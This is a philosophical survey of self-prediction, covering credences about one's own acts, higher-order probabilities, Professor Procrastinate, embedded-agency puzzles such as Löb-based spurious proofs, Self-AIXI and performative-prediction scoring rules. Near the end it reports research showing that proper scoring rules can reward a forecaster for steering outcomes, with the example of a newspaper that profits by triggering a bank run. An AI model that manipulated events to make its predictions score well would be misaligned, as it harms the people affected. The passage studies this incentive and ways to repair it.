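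His derivation depends on a condition that, as Kyburg points out, suits some cases but not others. Once Maya supposes there is frost, how strongly she believes in it must make no further difference to her credence that she will run. This is reasonable if the ice itself would stop her. The condition fails if the thought of frost keeps her in bed, because then her belief matters as well as the weather.

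### Hume's endless doubts

Hume's version of the older regress is in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Someone who has done a long calculation can't be certain of the answer, because people make mistakes. His estimate of how often he makes mistakes may be wrong as well, and so may his opinion of that estimate. Hume thought each doubt must weaken the belief further, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

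*Till at last there remain nothing* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2020) examines Hume's argument with the example of Maurice, a mathematician who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Commentators have usually taken Hume to be multiplying probabilities. If each level of doubt contributes a factor of 0.9, Maurice's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.729, and approaches zero as the levels continue. Some commentators objected that a product of infinitely many factors below 1 can stay above zero if the factors approach 1 quickly enough. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept this but think the real mistake is to multiply at all.

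Maurice's answer can be right even if he was wrong to trust his arithmetic, since two slips may cancel out. Suppose he gives the answer a probability of 0.9 if his trust is justified and 0.5 if it isn't. If he is 90% sure that it is justified, his credence in the answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. With the same figures at every level, the next doubt lowers it to 0.844, and further doubts bring it closer to 5/6. Doubts can also raise his credence. If the two figures are 0.8 and 0.3, and he starts out 50% sure that his trust is justified, his credence begins at 0.55 and rises towards 0.6.

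Nicholas Rescher (2010) thought we would know effectively nothing about a claim if all anyone could say was that the probability is 0.9 that the probability is 0.9 that the claim has a probability of 0.9, and so on forever. In *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) reply that an endless hierarchy can still give the claim a definite probability. Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9 if the one above it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If p is the probability at every level, then p = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or p = 0.3 + 0.6p, so p = 0.75.

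Adding the doubts one at a time gives the same result. The claim starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.84, 0.804 and 0.782, and after ten doubts it is at 0.751. Each doubt changes the result by only 0.6 times as much as the one before. The effect of each further doubt therefore shrinks to nothing, but the belief itself doesn't, as Hume thought it would.

*A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2013) uses a model with machines that make trick coins to show that such a hierarchy is consistent. With the figures above, one machine would make coins that land heads 90% of the time, and another would make coins that land heads 30% of the time. An assistant mixes their coins in a pile, in proportions set by the bias of coins from a second pair of machines. A third pair sets the proportions for the second pair's coins, and so on. As the number of pairs grows, the chance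 that a coin from the first pile lands heads approaches 0.75.

The 0.3 is an addition to Rescher's example, and the result depends heavily on it. The series approaches 0.5 if we replace the 0.3 with 0.1, and 0.83 if we replace it with 0.5. The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that every probability statement presupposes a certainty, and Hans Reichenbach disputed this with him for more than twenty years. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Probabilistic Regress*, side with Reichenbach and show that such a series is harmless except in a small class of cases. They are right that no statement in the series has to be certain. But someone who has no idea whether the 0.3 should be 0.1 or 0.5 won't know what value the series approaches, and adding more levels won't help.

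Savage's second objection is much weaker, since an endless hierarchy need not be hard to interpret. Woodbury's objection still stands, because when the series settles at 0.75, Maurice or Maya simply has a credence of 0.75.

### When the belief affects the act

According to Miller's principle, given that Maya's credence in rain will be 0.3, she should have a credence of 0.3 in rain now, as long as she trusts her later judgement. For her run, the principle conflicts with what she knows about herself. If her response function is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, she runs on 35% of mornings after holding a credence of 0.3 that she will run, and on 50% after holding a credence of 0.6.

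Suppose Maya thinks at supper that her bedtime credence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. She should average the frequencies those credences would lead to, which gives 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.425, rather than the credences themselves, which average 0.45. Repeated correction then takes her to 0.4125, 0.40625 and on towards 0.4, the same fixed point she approached from 0.7.

Once her credence that she will run is 0.4, she can describe every higher level at once. She is certain that this is her credence, certain that she is certain, and so on. If she follows Miller's principle about her bedtime credence and accepts her response function, she must be certain that this credence will be 0.4, because the two rules agree only at a fixed point.

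The calculation has the same form as Hume's series, with 0.2 + 0.5p in place of 0.3 + 0.6p. In Hume's series, the 0.6 is the difference between two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3. If both lie strictly between 0 and 1 and stay the same at every level, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so the effect of further doubts always fades. With other response functions, the effect of further steps may not fade.

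Suppose f(p) = 1 − p, so that Maya runs less often the more she expects to. If she starts at 0.3, she should expect to run on 70% of mornings. If she adopts 0.7, she should expect 30%, and she is back where she began. Her credence alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, even though 0.5 is a fixed point. (The matching version of Hume's series would make each statement certainly true if the one above it was false, and certainly false if it was true.)

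So someone who reflects one step at a time might conclude that her question has no answer when it has one. Maya could solve for 0.5 directly, or move only halfway towards each new figure, which would take her from 0.3 to 0.5 in one step. Being unsure of her credence might also help her. If she thinks 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely, the average frequency is 0.5. But this depends on an even split. If she gives 0.3 a probability of 0.6 instead, she gets 0.54, then 0.46, then 0.54 again.

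### Whether you have to know what you believe

At her fixed point, Maya is certain of her own credence. Uchii (1973), in *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence*, made this kind of certainty a requirement of coherence. On his account, a person with beliefs about her own beliefs is coherent only if she obeys the usual probability rules and has credence p in something if and only if she is certain that her credence in it is p.

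The argument for this rule uses bets. Suppose Maya's credence in rain is 0.45, but she is only 80% sure of that. She will accept 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if her credence in rain is 0.45. Since it is, she has to pay out £1 and loses 20p whether or not it rains. If her credence were really 0.4 but she were certain it was 0.45, she would pay £1 for the same ticket and get nothing back.

Roush denies that this is the kind of sure loss that shows irrationality. Suppose a coin has already landed heads under a cup. Someone who sells a ticket on heads for half its prize will lose, and a bookmaker who has looked under the cup can take advantage of her. She has made no mistake in reasoning, because for all she knew the coin had landed tails. In the same way, Maya loses because she doesn't know her own credence in rain, which for all she knew could have been different.

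This reply assumes that people can be wrong about their own credences. Roush follows Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act, which makes such mistakes possible. They would be impossible if a credence were a feeling and everyone noticed their own feelings. One of her examples is an employer who sincerely denies any racial bias but keeps choosing some applicants over others with equally good CVs. Maya might likewise tell her sister that she has a credence of 0.7 in running, but never set an alarm or buy anything for breakfast after the run. Her sister could reasonably doubt that Maya's credence is that high.

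There is also an indirect argument for at least part of Uchii's rule, namely that a person who is certain what her credence is must be right. It starts from Miller's principle applied to one's own present credence, which Roush, following David Christensen, calls Self-Respect. Suppose Maya breaks the principle by having a credence of 0.6 in rain given that her credence in rain is 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she will sell a £1 ticket on rain for 40p. She will also buy one for 60p, on condition that the deal is off if her credence isn't 0.4. The two tickets cancel out and she loses 20p. A small side bet ensures that she also loses if her credence isn't 0.4.

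Roush answers that a person can break Self-Respect without having two prices for the same ticket. Maya could treat the fact that she has a certain credence in rain as irrelevant to the weather. If her credence is 0.45, it then stays at 0.45 on the supposition that it is 0.6. If it were 0.6, it would stay at 0.6 on any such supposition. In either case she has only one betting rate for rain, so she can be badly wrong about her own beliefs without being open to a sure loss. Roush calls this principle No Gratuitous Interference.

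This seems right about rain, since Maya's opinion is no evidence about the weather beyond the evidence it rests on. Roush applies both principles only when the agent has no other opinions about probabilities that bear on the matter. Maya has such an opinion about her response function, so neither principle is meant for her run. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, then her credence that she will run, conditional on that credence being 0.6, should be 0.5. Self-Respect would make it 0.6, and No Gratuitous Interference would make it equal to her unconditional credence that she will run, whatever that is.

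Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, agree that people are often unsure of their own credences. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a credence is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358. But they think decision theory should rule out bets like the one on Maya's credence in rain. Their example is Jane, whose credence in rain is 1/2, though she is only 50% sure of that. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain isn't 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. Given her uncertainty, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so according to the usual theory she should take it, even though she is bound to lose because her credence is in fact 1/2.

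If Jane lost $1 on a similar bet on rain itself, she would just be unlucky, because someone with exactly her credences might have won, whereas anyone with her credences would lose the bet on her credence. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore propose that a rational agent never chooses an option that must turn out worse than the alternative, given her actual credences, values and options. Their "self-confident" theory meets this requirement by calculating expected utility on the supposition that she has the credences, values and options she in fact has. Under this theory, Jane should refuse the bet on her credence, and pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in rain is 1/2.

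The obvious objection is that Jane can't tell that this is the right price. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the usual theory has the same problem, since which acts it ranks best also depends on credences that people can't fully identify. That reply is fair if the theory only has to determine which acts are best, but it doesn't help someone who has to defend a number. If her sister asks why Jane paid nearly $1 for the ticket, Jane can't answer that her credence is 1/2, because she isn't sure that it is.

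How much this uncertainty matters to Maya depends on her response function. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a mistake of 0.1 about her own credence changes her predicted frequency by only 0.05, but for the contrary Maya a tiny mistake can make the prediction wrong.

### A sentence about your credence in it

Some sentences create the same difficulty without involving any act. One is "my credence in this sentence is below one half". If Maya's credence in it is 0.4, the sentence is true, and if she knows that her credence is 0.4, she can see that it is true, so her credence should be 1. But if her credence is 1, or any other value of at least one half, the sentence is false and her credence should be 0. At 0 the sentence is true again. So no credence is a fixed point, as with the contrary Maya's run.

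If Maya understands the sentence, she therefore can't obey both the probability rules and Uchii's condition. In a 2013 paper on a sentence of this kind, Michael Caie argued for giving up the probability rules. If the aim of belief is accuracy, the best credences for someone in her position break the rules. If Maya has a credence just below one half in the sentence and 0 in its negation, the sentence is true and her squared inaccuracy is only slightly above 0.25. Credences that obey the rules can't bring it below 0.5, as with the contrary Maya. Caie concluded that a rational person's credences may sometimes have to be incoherent.

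That conclusion assumes that a rational person knows exactly what her credences are. Roush has independent reasons for rejecting this, and she excludes such sentences from the scope of her two principles. In the same year as Caie's paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* how little self-knowledge has to be given up. An idealised reasoner whose language can describe its own probabilities can be coherent and still satisfy a slightly weakened version of Uchii's condition. Under this version, if the reasoner's probability for a sentence lies strictly between rational numbers a and b, it is certain that the probability lies strictly between them.

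The reasoner assigns the troublesome sentence a probability of exactly 1/2. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and within any other margin around 1/2, however small. But it gives only a 50% chance that the probability is below 1/2. This matches its probability for the sentence because it can't tell exactly 1/2 from a value that is lower by less than any margin it can state. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such probabilities exist, but doesn't provide a way to compute them.

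The contrary Maya could be coherent in the same way if she were slightly unsure of her own credence. Suppose her credence that she will run is exactly 0.5, but she thinks it is equally likely to be just below 0.5, in which case she will run, or 0.5 or more, in which case she will stay in bed. She then gives herself a 50% chance of running, which matches her credence. But because her credence is in fact 0.5, she stays in bed every time, so her forecast is off by 0.5 even though her beliefs are coherent.

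## Using a self-prediction in a decision

Suppose Maya's credence that she will run tomorrow is 0.375. Tonight she can use that number to decide whether to buy extra food for a breakfast after the run. But when she is deciding whether to run, it won't help her. If she treated "I will probably stay in bed" as a reason to get up, and it persuaded her, she would no longer be likely to stay in bed and the reason would be gone. She can't treat it as a reason to stay in bed either, because she can still overturn the prediction. The philosopher Stephen White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, accepts this part of Spohn and Levi's argument, but notes that it covers only the act a person is choosing now. (Even there, cases like Death in Damascus are an exception, because the man's expected choice tells him where Death is.)

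### Professor Procrastinate

An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He could write a better review than anyone else, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote it. If he declines, somebody else will write a decent review. If he accepts and doesn't write it, there will be no review, which is the worst result. Nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but he expects to keep putting it off. Should he accept?

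Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) published the original case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) discusses a well-known version. Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by somebody else 6 and no review 0. Let p be his credence that he will write the review if he accepts. The expected value of accepting is then 10p and the value of declining is 6, so he should accept if p is above 0.6 and decline if it is below. The threshold depends on the alternative. If the other person's review were worth only 2, he should accept whenever p was above 0.2.

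He needs his credence that he will write the review, conditional on accepting the invitation. If he is almost sure to decline, his overall credence that he will write it is close to zero, but that is no reason to decline. Suppose he has accepted ten invitations and written three of the reviews. Laplace's rule gives 4/12, or about 0.33, so accepting is worth 3.3 and he should decline. Even 0.33 may be too high if he accepted those ten because he was keen on the books and isn't keen on this one.

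His confidence may also affect whether he writes. Suppose that 0.3 and 0.8 are both fixed points, so that either credence would be accurate if he held it. He should decline if his credence is 0.3 and accept if it is 0.8. Under the rule in *FixDT*, he should adopt 0.8 and accept, since that gives him 8 instead of 6, but he may not be able to make himself hold that credence.

### What he would do and what he could do

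Moral philosophers disagree about whether Procrastinate's expected failure affects what he ought to do. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists think he ought to decline, because declining would in fact turn out better than accepting (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019).

Possibilists in effect set p to 1, since Procrastinate could write the review. Actualists usually assume that there is a fact about whether he would write it, which makes p either 0 or 1. *Probabilism: An Open Future Solution to the Actualism/Possibilism Debate* offers an alternative for people who think that free choices require an open future. Procrastinate has to answer the editor before this dispute is settled. Even if there is a fact about whether he would write the review, he doesn't know it,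 so he needs a credence.

Actualism seems to give him duties that he can't fulfil together. He ought to say no, because he wouldn't write the review if he said yes, but he also ought to say yes and write it, since that is the best thing he can do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. His duty to say no exists only because he would fail to write the review after saying yes, and he is free to avoid that failure. If he said yes and wrote the review, he would have had no duty to say no.

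### The charge of bad faith

White begins with a man who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. When his friends tell him he should save it, he agrees but explains that he was only making a prediction. He seems to be treating his own conduct as something to speculate about rather than decide, an attitude Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

Marušić similarly says that people are guilty of "epistemic evasion" when they use evidence to settle whether they will do something that is up to them, instead of considering the reasons for doing it. White tests this by asking whether a woman evades responsibility if she emails her mother on Mother's Day instead of phoning. A kind call would be best, but their calls usually go badly, and she expects to say something cruel. An email would be a bit cold but wouldn't hurt her mother.

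White thinks she isn't. She believes she can't settle now how she will speak on the phone, because she would probably abandon any resolution she made. But she can still accept that she would be choosing her words and would be to blame for them. People who know their own faults have a responsibility to manage them, and they can't do that without predicting when the faults will show.

The philosopher David Enoch objects that if someone tells you to save a drowning child, "I'm not going to" is no answer. White replies that being unwilling to do something now doesn't remove a person's reasons to do it, but expecting to be unwilling later can affect what she should do in the meantime. So Procrastinate can decline the invitation today because he expects to be unwilling to write later, but when the time comes to write, he can't excuse himself by saying that he isn't going to.

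Marušić also worries that people who plan around their predictions stop giving their reasons full weight. White answers with the example of Green, a criminal standing outside a police station. Green thinks that if he goes in to confess, he will probably walk out again without speaking. He may still have good reason to go in, because confessing matters so much and his low credence doesn't weaken the reasons for it. If confessing is worth 100, staying outside 0 and a failed attempt −1, for instance, he should go in whenever his chance of confessing is above about 1%.

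### White's limit on self-prediction

White thinks calculating expected value this way can still excuse too much. In one of his examples, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and thinks he will tell it eventually, so he tells it now, when it will get a laugh. Suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, telling it now 2 and telling it later 0. If Pierre has a 10% chance of keeping it, trying to keep it has an expected value of only 1, which is less than the value of telling it now.

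White's "anti-opportunism constraint" is meant to rule this out. It allows a person to choose the second-best course only if she can justify it without relying on reasons that also favour it over the best course. The laugh favours telling now over telling later, but it also favours telling now over keeping the secret, and in that comparison it is outweighed. Pierre's expected failure doesn't entitle him to count it. Without the laugh, telling now is worth 0 and Pierre should try to keep the secret. The email passes this test because the reason for sending it is to avoid hurting the mother, and a kind call would also avoid that.

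The constraint can change Procrastinate's threshold. Suppose that 4 of the 6 points for declining come from the other person's review and 2 from a free weekend. He would lose the weekend if he accepted, because he would read the book even if he never wrote about it. The free weekend favours declining over writing the review, so White would leave it out. If nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

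That seems right at 0.5, where accepting gives the book's author an expected 5 and declining gives only 4. But at 0.41, requiring Procrastinate to give up a weekend worth 2 for an expected gain of 0.1 seems too strict. Pierre's case may be more convincing because telling the secret now is the betrayal he predicts. He presents his prediction as one about later acts, but he makes it true by his choice now. Procrastinate doesn't make his prediction true by declining, because declining an invitation isn't putting off a review.

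White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking. She keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably start again, and the pack would then save her $10. Wanting to save money doesn't conflict with quitting for good, so the constraint allows her to keep the pack. White considers adding a rule that would give less weight to the costs of failure when an act helps the person succeed, as throwing the pack away would. But expected value may be enough here. If quitting is worth $10,000 to Patty and throwing the pack away raises her chance of success by one percentage point, doing so gains her $100 on average and costs her at most $10.

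### Certainty that protects a mistake

Predictions of the present act can cause two errors in a calculation. Both are easiest to see in idealised programs that reason about themselves.

Jeffrey's theory divides by the agent's credence in an act, so if the agent is certain it won't perform the act, the act's value is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that evaluates its options this way can't compare them once it is certain which one it will choose, though Hieronymi may be right that a person can be certain how she will choose and still have to make the choice.

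*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the danger with a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is built to maximize its money. Suppose the program is certain that it will take the $5, and also believes that it would get nothing if it took the $10. Its probabilities can't show that the second belief is false, because the expected payoff conditional on an action with probability zero is undefined. As long as it holds that belief, it takes the $5 and never finds out what it would get by taking the $10.

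A program can even reach this position through a proof. Suppose it has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what it would get from each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would yield more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the program found a proof of this, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the statement has a proof, it is true.

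That is enough to prove the statement. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, you can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Its reasoning contains no logical mistake, so thinking for longer won't help.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that this program is slightly rigged, because it takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. A fairer program could look for the shortest proofs about both bills and take the bill that comes out better. It would take the $10 in this simple problem, but if its surroundings were harder to predict, the shortest proof might again be spurious.

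Making the program slightly uncertain of its own action avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't ensure sensible answers. Suppose a robot would get 5 for going left and 10 for going right. It believes that it will go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it would also do other foolish things and end up with −100. The probability of each outcome given that it goes right is now well defined, but it reflects only cases in which the robot is damaged. The robot therefore values going right at −100 and always goes left.

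### The cost of occasional exploration

Demski and Garrabrant next suggest that the agent sometimes take each action at random, which they call epsilon-exploration. An agent that does this will eventually take the $10 and observe the result. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Exploring costs little in this example. If the program picks a bill at random 2% of the time, it takes the $5 on 1% of occasions and averages $9.95. In other situations, a random act can be disastrous. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant points out that an exploring agent will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. An agent with a 1% chance of doing so on each occasion has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 occasions.

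A commenter suggested giving each action an infinitely small probability, so that the division works but the agent never explores. Garrabrant replied that this works only if the random source behind those probabilities affects nothing except the agent's act. He thought giving the agent such a source would amount to building in causal decision theory.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because doing something unpredictably may have different results from doing it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and won't hire someone who would normally steal. A theft that happens only as a rare experiment may go unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if it made stealing its normal choice, the interviewer wouldn't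 hire it.

People rarely have trouble taking the $10, because they think about the money and ignore what sort of person would take the $5. But Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody yet knows how to turn this into a general method. People do often fall into a milder form of the trap. If Maya is sure that she would hate running in the rain, she never tries it, so her diary will contain no evidence that she is wrong.

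### Mistaking an act for evidence

The second error is to treat your own act as evidence for something that only an observer could learn from it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, where one holds a frog and the other a prize, which is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A program learns to predict the expert's choices and what the expert finds.

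When the program observes the expert opening box 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1/2 × 1)/(1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1 that the prize is there, because the expert would never open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The program then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking each box with probability 1/2. If it picks box 1 and applies the same calculation to its own choice, it again assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would do the same after picking box 2, but its actual chance is 1/2 either way.

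Ortega and colleagues say the program should treat its own choice as an intervention. It should calculate as though something outside the model had set the choice, and remove the link between the prize's location and the box that gets opened. The choice then provides no evidence about the location, so the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2, and so does the chance of finding it. Once the program looks inside the box, it can update on what it sees.

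Later evidence may not correct the error. Suppose the expert is right only 90% of the time, and the program glimpses the contents of the box it has opened. The glimpse looks like a frog 70% of the time if there is a frog and 30% of the time if there is a prize. If the program treated its choice as evidence, it started with a credence of 0.9 in the prize, and a glimpse that looks like a frog lowers this to (0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 0.79. If it treated its choice as an intervention, the same glimpse lowers its credence from 0.5 to 0.3.

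Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the program already knows where the prize is. They also agree if its choice of a box causes someone to put the prize there. To intervene correctly, the program therefore has to know what causes what, and it may not be able to work this out from a record of choices and results alone.

Ramsey similarly held that a present choice can be evidence about the past for other people, but not for the person choosing. Causal decision theory avoids the program's error by always treating the agent's act as an intervention. A defender of evidential decision theory can avoid it too, because the program's statistics come from an expert who knew where the prize was. The program doesn't know, so it doesn't belong in that reference class. In other cases an agent may belong to the class. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt,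 Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats. Suppose 10% of people have it, and 80% of them would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of everyone else. About 31% of the people who pet the kitten would then have the parasite. Someone who is typical of this population and feels like petting the kitten may have evidence that she has the parasite, even though petting the kitten can't infect her. The prize-or-frog example doesn't settle whether that evidence should affect her choice.

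Everitt and colleagues also require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, so that the agent can condition on any action. They admit that the model will then be wrong about an agent that always follows a fixed rule.

### An agent that is uncertain of its own policy

An agent that makes many decisions in a row has to plan or predict its later acts while choosing its present one. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised, plans them all. It considers every computable environment it might be in and works out the best action for each possible future. Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later acts instead of planning them.

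Self-AIXI has credences about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI raises its credence in the policies that have predicted its actions well. It calculates the value of an action by assuming that it will take the action now and then behave as its credences predict. It then takes the action with the highest value.

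Suppose a program of this kind repeatedly receives Procrastinate's invitation, and starts with a credence of 0.3 that it will write the review if it accepts. Accepting seems worth 3 and declining 6, so it declines. But if it had accepted, it would later have compared 10 for writing with 0 for not writing, and would have written the review. Its prediction is wrong, but because it always declines, it never observes what it would do after accepting.

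Now let the program accept one invitation in a hundred at random. Suppose its credence of 0.3 counts for as much as having seen three reviews after ten acceptances. If it then writes the review each time it accepts, its credence rises to 11/18, or about 0.61, after eight more acceptances. That is above the threshold of 0.6, so from then on it usually accepts. This takes about 800 invitations. (Occasional exploration wouldn't help Procrastinate, because his prediction that he won't write may well be right.)

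Self-AIXI can learn about itself from its own acts without making the prize-or-frog mistake. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that Self-AIXI assumes its policy and environment are independent. Its acts therefore change its credences about its policy, but not about which environment it is in.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that their argument works only if Self-AIXI gives some credence to its actual policy. This is hard to arrange, because that policy depends on the agent's credences about its policies. If the agent considers only policies that an ordinary program could carry out, its own may not be one of them.

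A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program can consult the oracle. A program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output "left", and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random so that the program outputs "left" exactly half the time, which in effect picks a fixed point.

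In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) let Self-AIXI consider every policy that a program with a particular reflective oracle could carry out. They prove that a version of Self-AIXI's own policy is then one of them, provided it can break ties between actions at random. The result also holds if the environment can use the same oracle. So an agent can have credences about its own policy, act on them and still give its actual policy a positive probability.

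This doesn't show that Self-AIXI ends up acting well. Wyeth and colleagues note that the original argument also needed a technical condition about situations the agent's policy doesn't lead to, and that no choice of policies and environments had been shown to meet it. They also correct the original formula for valuing an action, which didn't use the action being considered to update the agent's credences about its own policy. Procrastinate would make the same mistake if he ignored accepting the invitation as evidence about whether he would write.

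In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the technical condition by making Self-AIXI explore. They prove that the agent's expected reward eventually gets close to the maximum possible and stays there, if its own policy is among those it considers and the real environment is among its hypotheses. The reward never quite reaches that maximum because the agent keeps taking random actions.

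How close it gets depends on how rarely it explores. Kim and Lee give exact figures for a related agent of their own, which predicts its future reward directly. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, each step counts 1% less than the one before, and the agent must eventually come within 0.05 of the best value. Under their theorem, it can then explore on at most one step in 20,000. An agent that explores so rarely may take a very long time to correct a false belief about an action it avoids, and the theorem sets no upper limit on that time.

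## Checking self-predictions against what people and models do

Suppose that every night for a hundred nights, Maya writes down the probability that she will run the next morning. She then groups the nights by the probability she gave and counts the runs that followed. On 40 nights she said 0.3, and she ran on 14 of the mornings after, a frequency of 0.35. On the other 60 she said 0.8, and she ran on 39, a frequency of 0.65. The gap of 0.05 could easily be luck, but the gap of 0.15 is nearly three times the standard error for 60 mornings, so she is probably overconfident on the evenings when she feels keen.

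Grouping tests only calibration. Maya ran on 53 of the hundred mornings, so she would have been perfectly calibrated if she had said 0.53 every night, but her sister couldn't have used that to decide when to cook breakfast. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards a forecaster for distinguishing mornings when a run is more likely from those when it is less likely. Like the earlier measure of inaccuracy, it uses the squared distance from the truth, but it counts only the probability given to running. If Maya says 0.8, she scores 0.04 if she runs and 0.64 if she doesn't, and lower is better. Her average over the hundred nights is 0.242. She would have scored 0.249 by saying 0.53 every time, and 0.228 by saying 0.35 and 0.65 instead of 0.3 and 0.8.

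### How influence changes the best answer

If an event has probability q whatever the forecaster says, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't affect the second term, so she does best by forecasting q, which makes the first term zero. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the true probability is always the only best forecast.

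For Maya's run, q becomes f(p), the frequency that her credence produces, so she can affect both terms. Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and she believes the number she gives. Her expected score is then 0.2 + 0.1p, so her best forecast is 0, which scores 0.20. The calibrated forecast, 0.4, scores 0.24. If she forecasts 0, she still runs on one morning in five, and this error adds 0.04 to her score. But the second term falls by 0.08, because a run that happens 20% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 40% of the time.

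Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the same problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any credence strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has that credence as its only fixed point and a slope never steeper than 1, but for which some other forecast scores better. They also show that, for a smooth response function drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1. The Brier score shows why. A small step away from a fixed point adds only the square of a small error to the first term, but it changes the second term in proportion to the step. Unless the second term happens to be flat there, a step in one direction or the other improves the score.

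The errors can be large. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 random response functions, the average straight-line distance between the best forecast under the Brier score and the probabilities it produced was 0.10.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which a forecast p of a bank run leads to a run with probability p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A newspaper that forecasts 0.1 is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. If it instead forecasts a run with certainty, the probability of a run rises to about 0.95 and the expected score improves to 0.054, so a newspaper rewarded by Brier score has an incentive to cause a run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple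 class of rules that avoids this in its model.

### Repairing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes and f has a known maximum steepness, a suitable proper rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to calibrated. Their proof uses exponential payments. For instance, Maya's sister could pay her e^(50p) × (51 − 50p) if she runs and e^(50p) × (1 − 50p) if she doesn't, in some tiny unit of money, with Maya paying her sister when the amount is negative. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, Maya's best forecast is then 0.42, and she will run on 41% of mornings.

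The payments under this rule are very uneven, though. A small error costs Maya about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, so she has little reason to be careful about the lower number. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that works this well is similarly uneven. With three outcomes, such as the park, the canal and bed, any given limit on the forecast's influence still leaves some error that no proper rule can prevent.

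Maya's sister could instead stop rewarding Maya for influencing the frequency of runs. She could use the repeated correction that took Maya from 0.7 towards 0.4, as long as Maya treats the frequency as fixed at each step, because Maya then gains nothing by making runs rarer. But for some response functions, the corrections never settle on one value.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probabilities it leads to. Maya could do this by holding the same credence on two nights and multiplying her two signed errors. If the mornings are independent, the product averages (p − f(p))², which is the first term of her expected Brier score and leaves out the second. A forecast of 0 now scores 0.04 on average and a forecast of 0.4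 scores 0, so the calibrated forecast gets the better score. However, the method requires pairs of comparable mornings.

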